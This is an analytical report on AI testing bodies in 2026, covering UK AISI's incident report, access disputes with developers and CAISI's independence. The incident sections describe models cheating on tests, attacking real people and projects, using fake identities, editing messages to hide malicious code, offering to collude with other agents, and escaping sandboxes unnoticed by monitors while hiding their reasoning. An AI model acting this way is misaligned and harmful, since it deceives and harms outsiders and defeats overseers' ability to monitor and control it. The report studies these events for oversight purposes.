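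Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. The institute checks the records behind its published scores by hand and knows of no case in which cheating inflated them. But METR, an independent American evaluator, found that cheating significantly affected its test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

In one case, more serious than the rest, the testers had set up an exercise incorrectly, leaving no permitted solution. The model then ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own test system. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The institute published the case on 21 July and discovered something worse a week later.

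### The UK AISI incident of summer 2026

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. A model under test had submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. The institute stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of seven models on two cyber ranges over 122 runs. The testers deliberately connected the models to the internet, as a human attacker would be, and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. In 10 runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

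In the worst case, Mythos 5 created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept its code. When people publicly questioned the code, the model edited its earlier messages to look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

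The testers were partly at fault. Some of their instructions wrongly prohibited the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried the prohibited solution in 7 of the 10 runs with such instructions, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But it also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, and no system monitored the runs in real time. The institute conceded that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

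The institute published its report on 4 August, one week after the discovery, which is fast for a public office reporting its own mistakes and those of two companies whose cooperation it needs. The report did not name the other five models, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of 35. These were the only 10 runs with such misbehavior, so the five unnamed models did nothing comparable in their 44 runs.

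Both sides changed their practices. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around 1 October, after restricting internet access, introducing live monitoring and changing how it designs tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour. It paused some outside cyber tests and tightened containment, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. For about two months, then, the government had less information than usual about what new models could do in an attack.

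### Why did newer models behave better?

UK AISI and Anthropic investigated the incident separately but shared transcripts and discussed their findings, and both published on 23 October. They agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models behaved much better, but they disagreed about the reason.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested for UK AISI whether Mythos 5 had attacked a real maintainer because it believed the maintainer was part of the exercise. They took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test, and let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer.

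With about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. So a mistaken belief that the target was fictional can't fully explain the attacks. Six of the seven models in this experiment often carried out attacks that, when asked, they described as harmful. The exception was Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5.

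Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed to the improvement. In its own simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%, according to eWeek. Järviniemi and colleagues thought Opus 5.5's results might be partly explained by how it more often wrote that its behaviour was probably being tested, and models that wrote this generally did not attack.

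Suppose a model attacks in 80% of runs when it takes the situation as real and in 10% when it suspects a test. If it never suspects a test, its attack rate is 80%. If a later version suspects one in 70% of runs, the rate falls to 31%, even though the model is no safer in real situations. These figures are invented, but the fall is about the same as the one Anthropic measured.

Both explanations may be partly right, and UK AISI did not claim that training had failed. It could not settle the question without detailed information about how Anthropic trained the models. Anthropic has that information, but it also has an interest in the more flattering explanation. More realistic simulations would help, though they are getting harder to build. The testers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

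### Models that are harder to monitor

UK AISI's most recent report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), describes the same difficulty. Companies increasingly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In pre-deployment tests, the researchers found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

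One such property is that a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems. Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

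In another experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

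In 96% of runs in a separate pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Good behaviour under those conditions is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, but bad behaviour is still informative because a model that misbehaves when it suspects it is being watched is unlikely to do better unobserved. Adverse findings are therefore becoming more valuable than reassuring ones, and the public loses more when a tester withholds them.

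The developers gave similar accounts of their own products. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in how easily GPT-6 Astra could be monitored. When several companies have the same problem, none of them has much to lose by admitting it. The report also covers a model code-named DERWENT, which escaped unnoticed in 32% of attempts. UK AISI did not disclose who made it, so readers can't hold the developer to account or even tell whether the model is another of Anthropic's.

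### How much testing stays private?

The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The exact number of its public reports is hard to establish, but even ten would leave at least three quarters of those evaluations out of public view. The centre has since stopped publishing its research, and UK AISI's posts also cover only part of its own testing.

The American reports that did appear in the summer of 2026 contain several findings on Chinese models. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, and described GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed". Later in July the British and American testers published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models in cyber ability.

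GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so testers can download it without the developer's permission. This makes q zero in the tester's condition, so the theory predicts that testers will publish freely. The pattern fits the prediction but does not prove it, because the centre also has instructions to assess foreign competitors. Comparing open and closed models from American companies would be a better test, because the political motive is weaker there.

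Confidentiality is sometimes justified, since a full report on a weapons test or an unrepaired flaw could help attackers. But this reason applies much more to the details of a test than to the fact that it took place.

### Has a government test ever stopped a release?

No developer seems to have said publicly that a government test made it delay or cancel a release. The nearest case is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted voluntarily. The suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 came from an order under export law, not a testing body's decision.

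There are several possible reasons why no launch delays are publicly known. The tests may not have found anything serious enough to justify a delay, or companies may have fixed problems before launch without mentioning it. Outsiders rarely know a company's planned launch date, so they wouldn't notice a week's delay. Companies may also have received serious warnings and gone ahead. The public record doesn't show which of these happened, so the lack of known delays is not good evidence that testing has no effect.

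In one of the gravest incidents of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing on a cyber benchmark called ExploitGym, according to Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026). Government testers were not involved. The models included one that OpenAI had not yet released. A government office that receives a model shortly before launch depends on the company to report what the model did months earlier, because the office cannot observe it.

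### Telling reliable disclosure from selective disclosure

Testers themselves made nearly all the findings in the public record. These findings show that UK AISI is at least sometimes willing to publish unwelcome results. They provide much less evidence of whether developers volunteer bad news, because outsiders seldom learn when a company first knew about a danger.

Comparing when a company's staff found each problem with when they told the testers could help show whether the company discloses problems reliably. A reliable company would report problems promptly however serious they were, while a selective one would report minor flaws quickly and serious ones late or never. After several rounds of testing, an auditor with access to internal records could check this without publishing any technical details.

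To judge the testers, outsiders need a list of completed tests and a rough count of how many had adverse findings. Suppose an office has carried out 40 evaluations, 10 of them with adverse findings, and publishes eight. If it chose the eight at random, about two would be adverse, and the chance that none would be is only about 8%. Eight reports with no adverse findings would therefore be a reason to suspect that the office had published selectively.

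A tester that runs the same test on every model and publishes all the scores also has less room to choose which results to include than one that reports on a single model. UK AISI came close to the first approach in its report on cheating, which compared five models from two companies over the same number of runs.

Readers also need to know who could edit a report. METR's staff reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report for the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, that it redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes after its comments. UK AISI's posts on Mythos Preview's hacking, on sabotage and on cheating contain no such statement, so readers don't know what the developers saw or changed beforehand. If Anthropic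 had vetoed METR's review, the statement would have gone unpublished too, and outsiders would not have known a review was missing unless METR had published a list of the reviews it had agreed to carry out.

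## What happened when access was withheld?

Developers have kept new models from UK AISI several times since 2023. In the early cases the companies themselves were reluctant or slow. In 2026 the US government also began to influence who outside the United States could use American models, and when.

### Early refusals and delays

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British government announced that leading AI companies had agreed to let governments test new models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not yet given UK AISI that access. Google DeepMind had come closest, by letting the institute test some Gemini models before their full release. Most of this came from unnamed sources, but Anthropic's Jack Clark said on the record that testing before release was a nice idea but very hard to carry out. Company insiders feared that other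 countries would demand the same access as Britain.

Whether these companies broke a promise is debatable, since the summit agreement was not legally binding. By the end of 2024, UK AISI had tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release, although it had no more power to compel the companies than in April. The American agreements of August 2024 probably helped, because the two institutes could then test together and spare the companies some duplicate work.

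Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 is better documented, because the company confirmed to TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after releasing it. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking safety pledges from a 2024 summit in Seoul, which Google denied. UK AISI does not seem to have held the delay against the company, since it announced a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December. Critics also faulted xAI in July 2025 for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report, but their complaint was about public disclosure, not access for government testers.

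### Britain's dependence on Washington

Most of the models UK AISI tests are American, so the US government can interrupt the institute's work even when developers are willing to cooperate. When the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the British government lobbied the White House for an exemption, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026). One source told the Telegraph that Britain had "zero chance" of special treatment, and US officials indicated that any relief would probably apply to all countries (Koopman, 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). The department lifted the controls at the end of the month, and no separate British exemption is known.

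The White House then moved from restricting models after release to restricting them beforehand. In late June, its Office of the National Cyber Director and its science policy office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, called this the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) argued that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, wrote in July that it was unclear whether Britain would have access to the most advanced AI, and on what terms.

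### The autumn of 2026

The table separates what companies and governments said openly from what unnamed sources told journalists.

| Date | Event | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.1 without UK AISI testing | UK AISI's director acknowledged it; Anthropic said only US organisations had access | British officials were worried |
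| Same week | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra after UK AISI testing | The Cabinet Office and UK AISI's director confirmed the testing | – |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Neither company answered a request to confirm whether it had withheld them | The White House had asked both companies to hold back new models |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request | Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment | A senior US official and a person familiar with the matter; a British official confirmed it a day later |
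| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has dropped the request | No immediate reply from the companies or Trump's representatives | The newspaper's report |
| December | UK AISI publishes results on a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 | The institute's own report | – |

Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that UK AISI did not test before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which followed up a Financial Times story. Anthropic had designed the model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and offered it only to vetted users. The company said it was "co-ordinating with the US government" to give more American and foreign partners access as quickly as possible (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

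The institute's British testers could still learn something about the model from Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic made generally available. According to eWeek, it is the same underlying model with some kinds of research blocked. But the testers could not see what a vetted user could do with the blocks removed. They also could not test the model in the weeks before launch, when a company can still change its safeguards before anyone is exposed.

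British officials were calmer in public than in private. The Cabinet Office said that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic" and pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) quotes the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, as saying it still had "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers". Privately, officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

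### Why did Anthropic hold the model back?

The timing invites suspicion because UK AISI had published its report on Mythos 5's attacks on real people and organisations during a test four weeks before the launch. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave no reason for leaving the institute out and did not connect the decision with that report. eWeek asked why Mythos 5.1 was different, since UK AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected American organisations after a US government review.

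Retaliation is nevertheless an unlikely explanation. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every foreign organisation, not just from its critics, and it kept working with UK AISI on the summer's incident. In its October report, Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). A company that wanted to punish testers for a finding would be unlikely to repeat it in such strong language.

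Both sides had paused some cyber tests after the incident, so the institute could not have run its usual range of them on Mythos 5.1 in August. This may also have contributed to the decision, but it can't fully explain it, because the institute tested GPT-6 Astra during the same pause.

Anthropic most likely withheld Mythos 5.1 because the US government asked it to, and Anthropic's own mention of coordination with Washington supports this. Several accounts, including Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), state that a White House request led to the decision. Kommersant dates the request to late September, but Anthropic had released the model on 1 September, so a request that late could not have been the cause. Either the White House had asked earlier than Kommersant thought, or Anthropic had anticipated what the White House wanted.

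### The White House request

Politico's 24 September story relied on a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The office wanted American testers to examine new models first so that the United States could secure its own systems before its partners received the models. The official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", which suggests Anthropic could have known of the policy before 1 September.

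The request is fairly well sourced, although no named official confirmed it. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, so people in both governments gave the same account. Neither company denied it. There is little evidence about whether the institute had early access to the three models that the companies had released two days before Politico's story. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts them as a second loss for the institute within a month, but infers this from the request. UK AISI studied Opus 5.5 for its October report on the incident, but anyone could use that model after 22 September, so the study doesn't show that the institute had it earlier.

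The request was only to let the United States go first, but in practice this could differ little from excluding Britain permanently. The framework that officials presented to companies in August allowed up to 30 days for the American review. If a developer hands over a model 40 days before launch and the review takes the full 30, UK AISI has ten days left, which is enough for its automated tests but not for its longer studies. If the developer allows only 30 days, the same review means UK AISI gets the model on launch day, even though nobody has refused to share it.

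This may also be how OpenAI could share GPT-6 Astra with Britain despite a policy that supposedly covered every new model. If American testers had finished early enough, OpenAI could have followed the policy and still given UK AISI time to test the model before launch. Whether they did is not publicly known.

### How access returned

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that UK AISI would again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reuters asked both companies named in the original request and Trump's representatives for comment but received no immediate response.

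The December results on Mythos 5.2 are better evidence that access had returned, at least for Anthropic's models. UK AISI had a pre-release version with its safeguards off, which only Anthropic could have supplied. The results do not show whether American testers had the model first, how long the British testers had to study it, or why the White House changed its mind. Narayan's lobbying is one possible reason, but American policy was changing anyway. Two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times.

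Regaining access did not make the British government more deferential. Narayan planned to warn in a speech on 12 October that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had recently promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek common international safety standards. UK AISI, which said that month that it had no wish to impose requirements, has more to lose than a minister if a developer takes offence.

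### Did anyone pay for breaking the understanding?

In a two-player game between Anthropic and UK AISI, Anthropic would have broken the understanding on 1 September. It faced few consequences. It received some bad press and worried some officials, but the Cabinet Office responded with a compliment, and there is no sign that the government reconsidered its other dealings with the company.

The institute had few ways to punish Anthropic. If it had refused to test the next Claude, it would have lost information and Anthropic would have avoided a test. A law requiring developers to share models would give Britain more leverage, though a developer might then face contradictory instructions from two governments.

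Forgiveness was probably the right response as well as the only practical one. Punishing a breach is useful if it changes the behaviour of whoever caused it. If Anthropic withheld the model because of the White House, a penalty would have hurt a company that was following its government's wishes, and the White House would have lost nothing. Testers who can't tell whether a developer was unwilling or under pressure are in a similar position to Green and Porter's cartel members.

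Forgiving every such case gives developers an excuse. A company with an embarrassing result could blame Washington when it withheld a model, and UK AISI would find this hard to check. Testers could partly address this by asking for other information. According to press accounts, the White House request concerned models. Anthropic had said in 2025 that government researchers also received internal security information, so a developer acting in good faith could perhaps have sent its own test results when it couldn't send the model. If it refused to send those too, the testers would have better grounds for suspicion.

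UK AISI kept publishing its findings after it lost access. On 28 September, four days after Politico's story, it published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks, and on 23 October the critical report by Järviniemi and colleagues on Mythos 5. Testers who were very worried about losing access would have found reasons to delay both.

This openness unfortunately gave developers a reason to withhold their models. OpenAI shared its model and received a critical public report, while there was no British pre-release report on Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic withheld it. A company that looked only at that month's publicity might conclude that sharing was a mistake. To share anyway, a company would have to value the private findings, or its standing with the testers, enough to accept the criticism.

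### Did the system mend itself?

There is a good case that voluntary cooperation recovered after access was withheld. UK AISI regained access within a few months, without a new law, and Anthropic gave it a sensitive version of the next Mythos model. The companies and the institute kept talking throughout. The 2024 and 2025 cases also fit this pattern, because companies that had been slow to share models later shared them voluntarily.

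But the events of autumn 2026 fit better with the view that a third party can stop the cooperation. According to the available accounts, the White House caused the interruption and then ended it. If the relationship between Anthropic and the institute had been strong enough to restore access on its own, access would probably have returned before the White House changed its position, and there is no evidence that it did. If the Telegraph is right about Narayan, Britain regained access through diplomacy between governments. Diplomacy is less dependable than a lasting interest in cooperation, since similar lobbying in June had apparently failed to win an exemption.

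Interruptions weaken developers' incentive to be honest more the longer they last. In the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 50% chance of discovery, a developer was better off being honest as long as hiding a finding gained it no more than 4.5. If each future round carried a 10% chance that Washington would block that round alone, this limit would fall only to about 4.1. With a 10% chance of a permanent ban instead, it would fall to about 2.1. A developer that expects interruptions to end soon therefore has nearly as much reason to stay on good terms with UK AISI as before.

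The public may lose more than governments do when American testers go first and British testers don't get to test at all. The US government can still learn of a developer's bad news, but its testing centre had stopped publishing its research by November. That month, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had also asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office.

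## How independent are the testing bodies?

The White House had been tightening its hold on the US centre for months before it asked officials there for informal reports. Since April 2026 the centre had lost two directors and been ordered to stop publishing reports on the models it tests. Critics worry that officials could now mute its findings "in deference to the tech industry", according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That would be capture, but to prove it by Carpenter and Moss's standard, the critics would have to show that the centre's conduct moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry deliberately helped to bring this about. They would therefore need evidence that the testers withheld or softened a finding and that a developer helped to make this happen.

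### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead the centre, but Burns lasted only four days. The department told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that it had decided to "move in a different direction" and had selected Chris Fall, a science official from the first Trump administration. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, stepped in to remove Burns. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and War Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

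Neither version looks like industry capture. A government eager to please Anthropic would have kept Burns, a former Anthropic employee. Neither account mentions a rival developer asking for Burns to go, though one might have welcomed it.

In May, Fall announced the centre's new testing agreements, saying that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential to understanding frontier AI" (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Fall resigned in July after three months in the job. Collins (2026) reported in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason. Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the commerce secretary that, according to public reporting, the White House had ousted both directors, but he also wrote in the same letter that Fall had resigned. Without a stated reason, the resignation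 is evidence of little beyond instability.

Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, also became acting director of the centre, which still had no permanent head in November. This turnover makes private disclosure harder, because a developer that shares bad news in confidence has to trust the person who receives it, and within four months that person could have been Burns, Fall or Raman.

### Who stopped the public reports?

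In early June, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to pause public reports on the models it reviews while the administration put Executive Order 14409 into effect. This account comes from Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. The Journal linked the pause to growing concern that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

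Security is a better reason to omit details from reports than to stop publishing reports. UK AISI has published how often models take over a simulated network without including instructions for doing so.

Rivalry inside the government may explain the executive order equally well. The Journal called the order a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials complained that it gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. Neither Gizmodo nor Transformer reports that a developer asked for the pause, and OpenAI had called for a stronger centre a week earlier.

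In May, before the pause, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website describing the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reports that it gave no explanation. In September the administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy over the group's lawsuit, but Cairncross's office later refused to hand over key documents on the August testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

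Members of Congress from both parties objected. On 26 June Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and the companies themselves. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote in August to request, by 1 September, the "specific justifications" for the directors' departures, the deleted web page and the blocked reports.

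An order of this kind has a much larger effect on a tester than the risk of losing access. In the earlier example, a tester with guaranteed access and a 10% chance of political punishment would publish only if it gained at least 2.7 by doing so. If a direct order makes punishment certain, the threshold rises to 27, even though no developer has threatened anything.

### Moving closer to the White House

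In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. The officials, whose names are not public, would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to manage the centre jointly, which would have been around the time Burns left.

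If so, the informal reporting that became public in November was a late step in a change that began in the spring. The evidence for each step is only moderately strong. The Associated Press's account of the informal reporting relies on two anonymous former officials, and the account of the planned transfer also relies on unnamed officials. But the accounts came from different news organisations and agree on the direction of the change.

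Defenders of the change argue that a centre closer to the president would have more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in June give their argument some support. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department blocked it. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Yet the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders. Testers who worked alongside those advisers might have influenced it more.

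Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The money had not arrived by November, when ABC News still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year. More influence inside government would not make the centre more independent either, because an official who helps to shape the president's AI policy is in a poor position to publish results that make that policy look bad.

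### Chinese models in public, American models in private

The centre still published some work after June, so the statement that it has stopped publishing its research is too broad. NIST lists three later reports, each on a Chinese model (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3). The centre also published guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft on how to measure whether AI helps people do dangerous tasks.

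The list has no recent report devoted to an American company's model, and this gap began before the June order. The last such report, on a joint test with the British, dates from the end of 2024. The centre has tested American models since then, including ChatGPT Agent in 2025, so it had material it could have published.

CAISI's reports on Chinese models were harsh at first. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* listed more weaknesses than strengths. Later reports were more balanced, including those on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4, the latter summarised in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. UK AISI worked with CAISI on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

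| Chinese model | Date | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Several DeepSeek models | September 2025 | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Tested November 2025 | Most capable Chinese model when released |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Most capable Chinese model the centre had tested; about eight months behind the leading American ones |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Probably the most capable open-weight model when released; mixed results on safeguards |
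| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Well behind the leading American models at hacking; safeguards did not stop it from trying |

CAISI also credited some Chinese safeguards, finding that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests and probably resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. These findings suggest that CAISI isn't simply trying to run down foreign products.

There are ordinary reasons for treating the two groups differently. The administration's AI Action Plan, in a passage quoted in Khanna's letter, instructed the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate". American developers supply their models under agreements that provide for private feedback, whereas the testers downloaded GLM-5.2, so its developer couldn't withdraw their access. A private warning can also do more good when one company controls the model and can fix it before release. Once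 people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't fix their copies, so a public warning is more useful to them.

The security reason for the June pause fits this pattern less well. The Kimi K3 report shows that the model will attempt offensive cyber operations, and the model's weights were due for release within days. If a careful report on Kimi K3 was safe to publish, a careful report on an American model probably was too, even though officials might reply that the American models are more dangerous because they are more capable, as the centre's own scores suggest.

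American models do appear in these reports for comparison. In a test of turning flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. In the assessment of Kimi K3 two weeks later, the model averaged 17 steps on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which were not named in that comparison. UK AISI had already published results of this kind under the models' names, so omitting them kept little confidential. The comparisons also make American products look good to most customers, though a high hacking score won't reassure everyone.

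The centre's missing censorship results make it harder to read every gap in its output as a favour to American firms, because those results would probably have embarrassed a Chinese company. The 2025 DeepSeek report listed censorship among the risks of Chinese models, and the Action Plan directed the centre to study it. Khanna complained that the centre had stopped publishing such results, and the GLM-5.2 report indeed has no section on censorship.

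Outsiders can learn far more from the centre about Chinese models than about American ones. This benefits American developers, but the comparison doesn't show that they arranged it. Outsiders also can't tell whether the centre softened its findings on American models, because they would need to compare its private results with public reports that don't exist.

### Money

The centre received $10 million in each of the three fiscal years to 2026, according to FedScoop. ABC News puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much as the centre. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund, for an American total of $15 million. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more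 than three times the staff.

A developer that dislikes a finding can't directly cut off the American testers' budget, because the money comes from Congress. A small budget is more likely to mean that the testers find less. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US centre. The American testers may have found flaws that they reported only in classified settings. But a developer that hides something has less to fear from an underfunded office, even if it doesn't influence anyone there.

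Industry does not seem to have kept the centre's funding low. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, sponsored a bill that would raise its funding to $20 million and write its role into law, and a House committee approved the bill unanimously. Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need nearly $100 million. An amendment for that amount failed in committee, partly because a rule limits how much a bill can authorise, according to two people who spoke to Transformer.

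OpenAI's support could still be self-interested. Voluntary testing, even by a better-funded centre, would restrict the company less than a licensing requirement. An earlier draft bill that offered the centre $100 million also contained a provision overriding state laws, which many Democrats thought too broad. Even so, OpenAI would have little reason to ask for stronger testers if it wanted them to be too weak to find anything.

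### Moves between companies and testing bodies

Governments recruit testers from the companies because few other people have the skills. Kratsios told the House hearing that the centre should attract talented people for "tours of duty", since the private sector can easily pay them more. These testers would often come from a developer and expect to return to one.

Burns came from Anthropic. Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, once led work at OpenAI on alignment, which means making models act as people intend. Elizabeth Kelly moved in the other direction. She directed the US institute when it signed its first agreement with Anthropic, and later joined the company. Under De Chiara and Schwarz's theory, her move would be worrying if it rewarded leniency. But while she was director, the institute helped to publish a finding unfavourable to Anthropic, that testers could usually get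 past Claude's built-in safeguards.

The careers of Burns, Christiano and Kelly show that a revolving door exists and make a shared outlook between testers and developers more likely, but these few moves do not show that it changed a result. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare the decisions of individual patent examiners, but outsiders don't know which AI testing staff wrote which findings, let alone which findings those staff left out.

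Some of UK AISI's senior staff have closer ties to government than to industry. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. These ties may make them less likely to be swayed by what developers want, but more likely to be swayed by what ministers want.

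### Governments as customers

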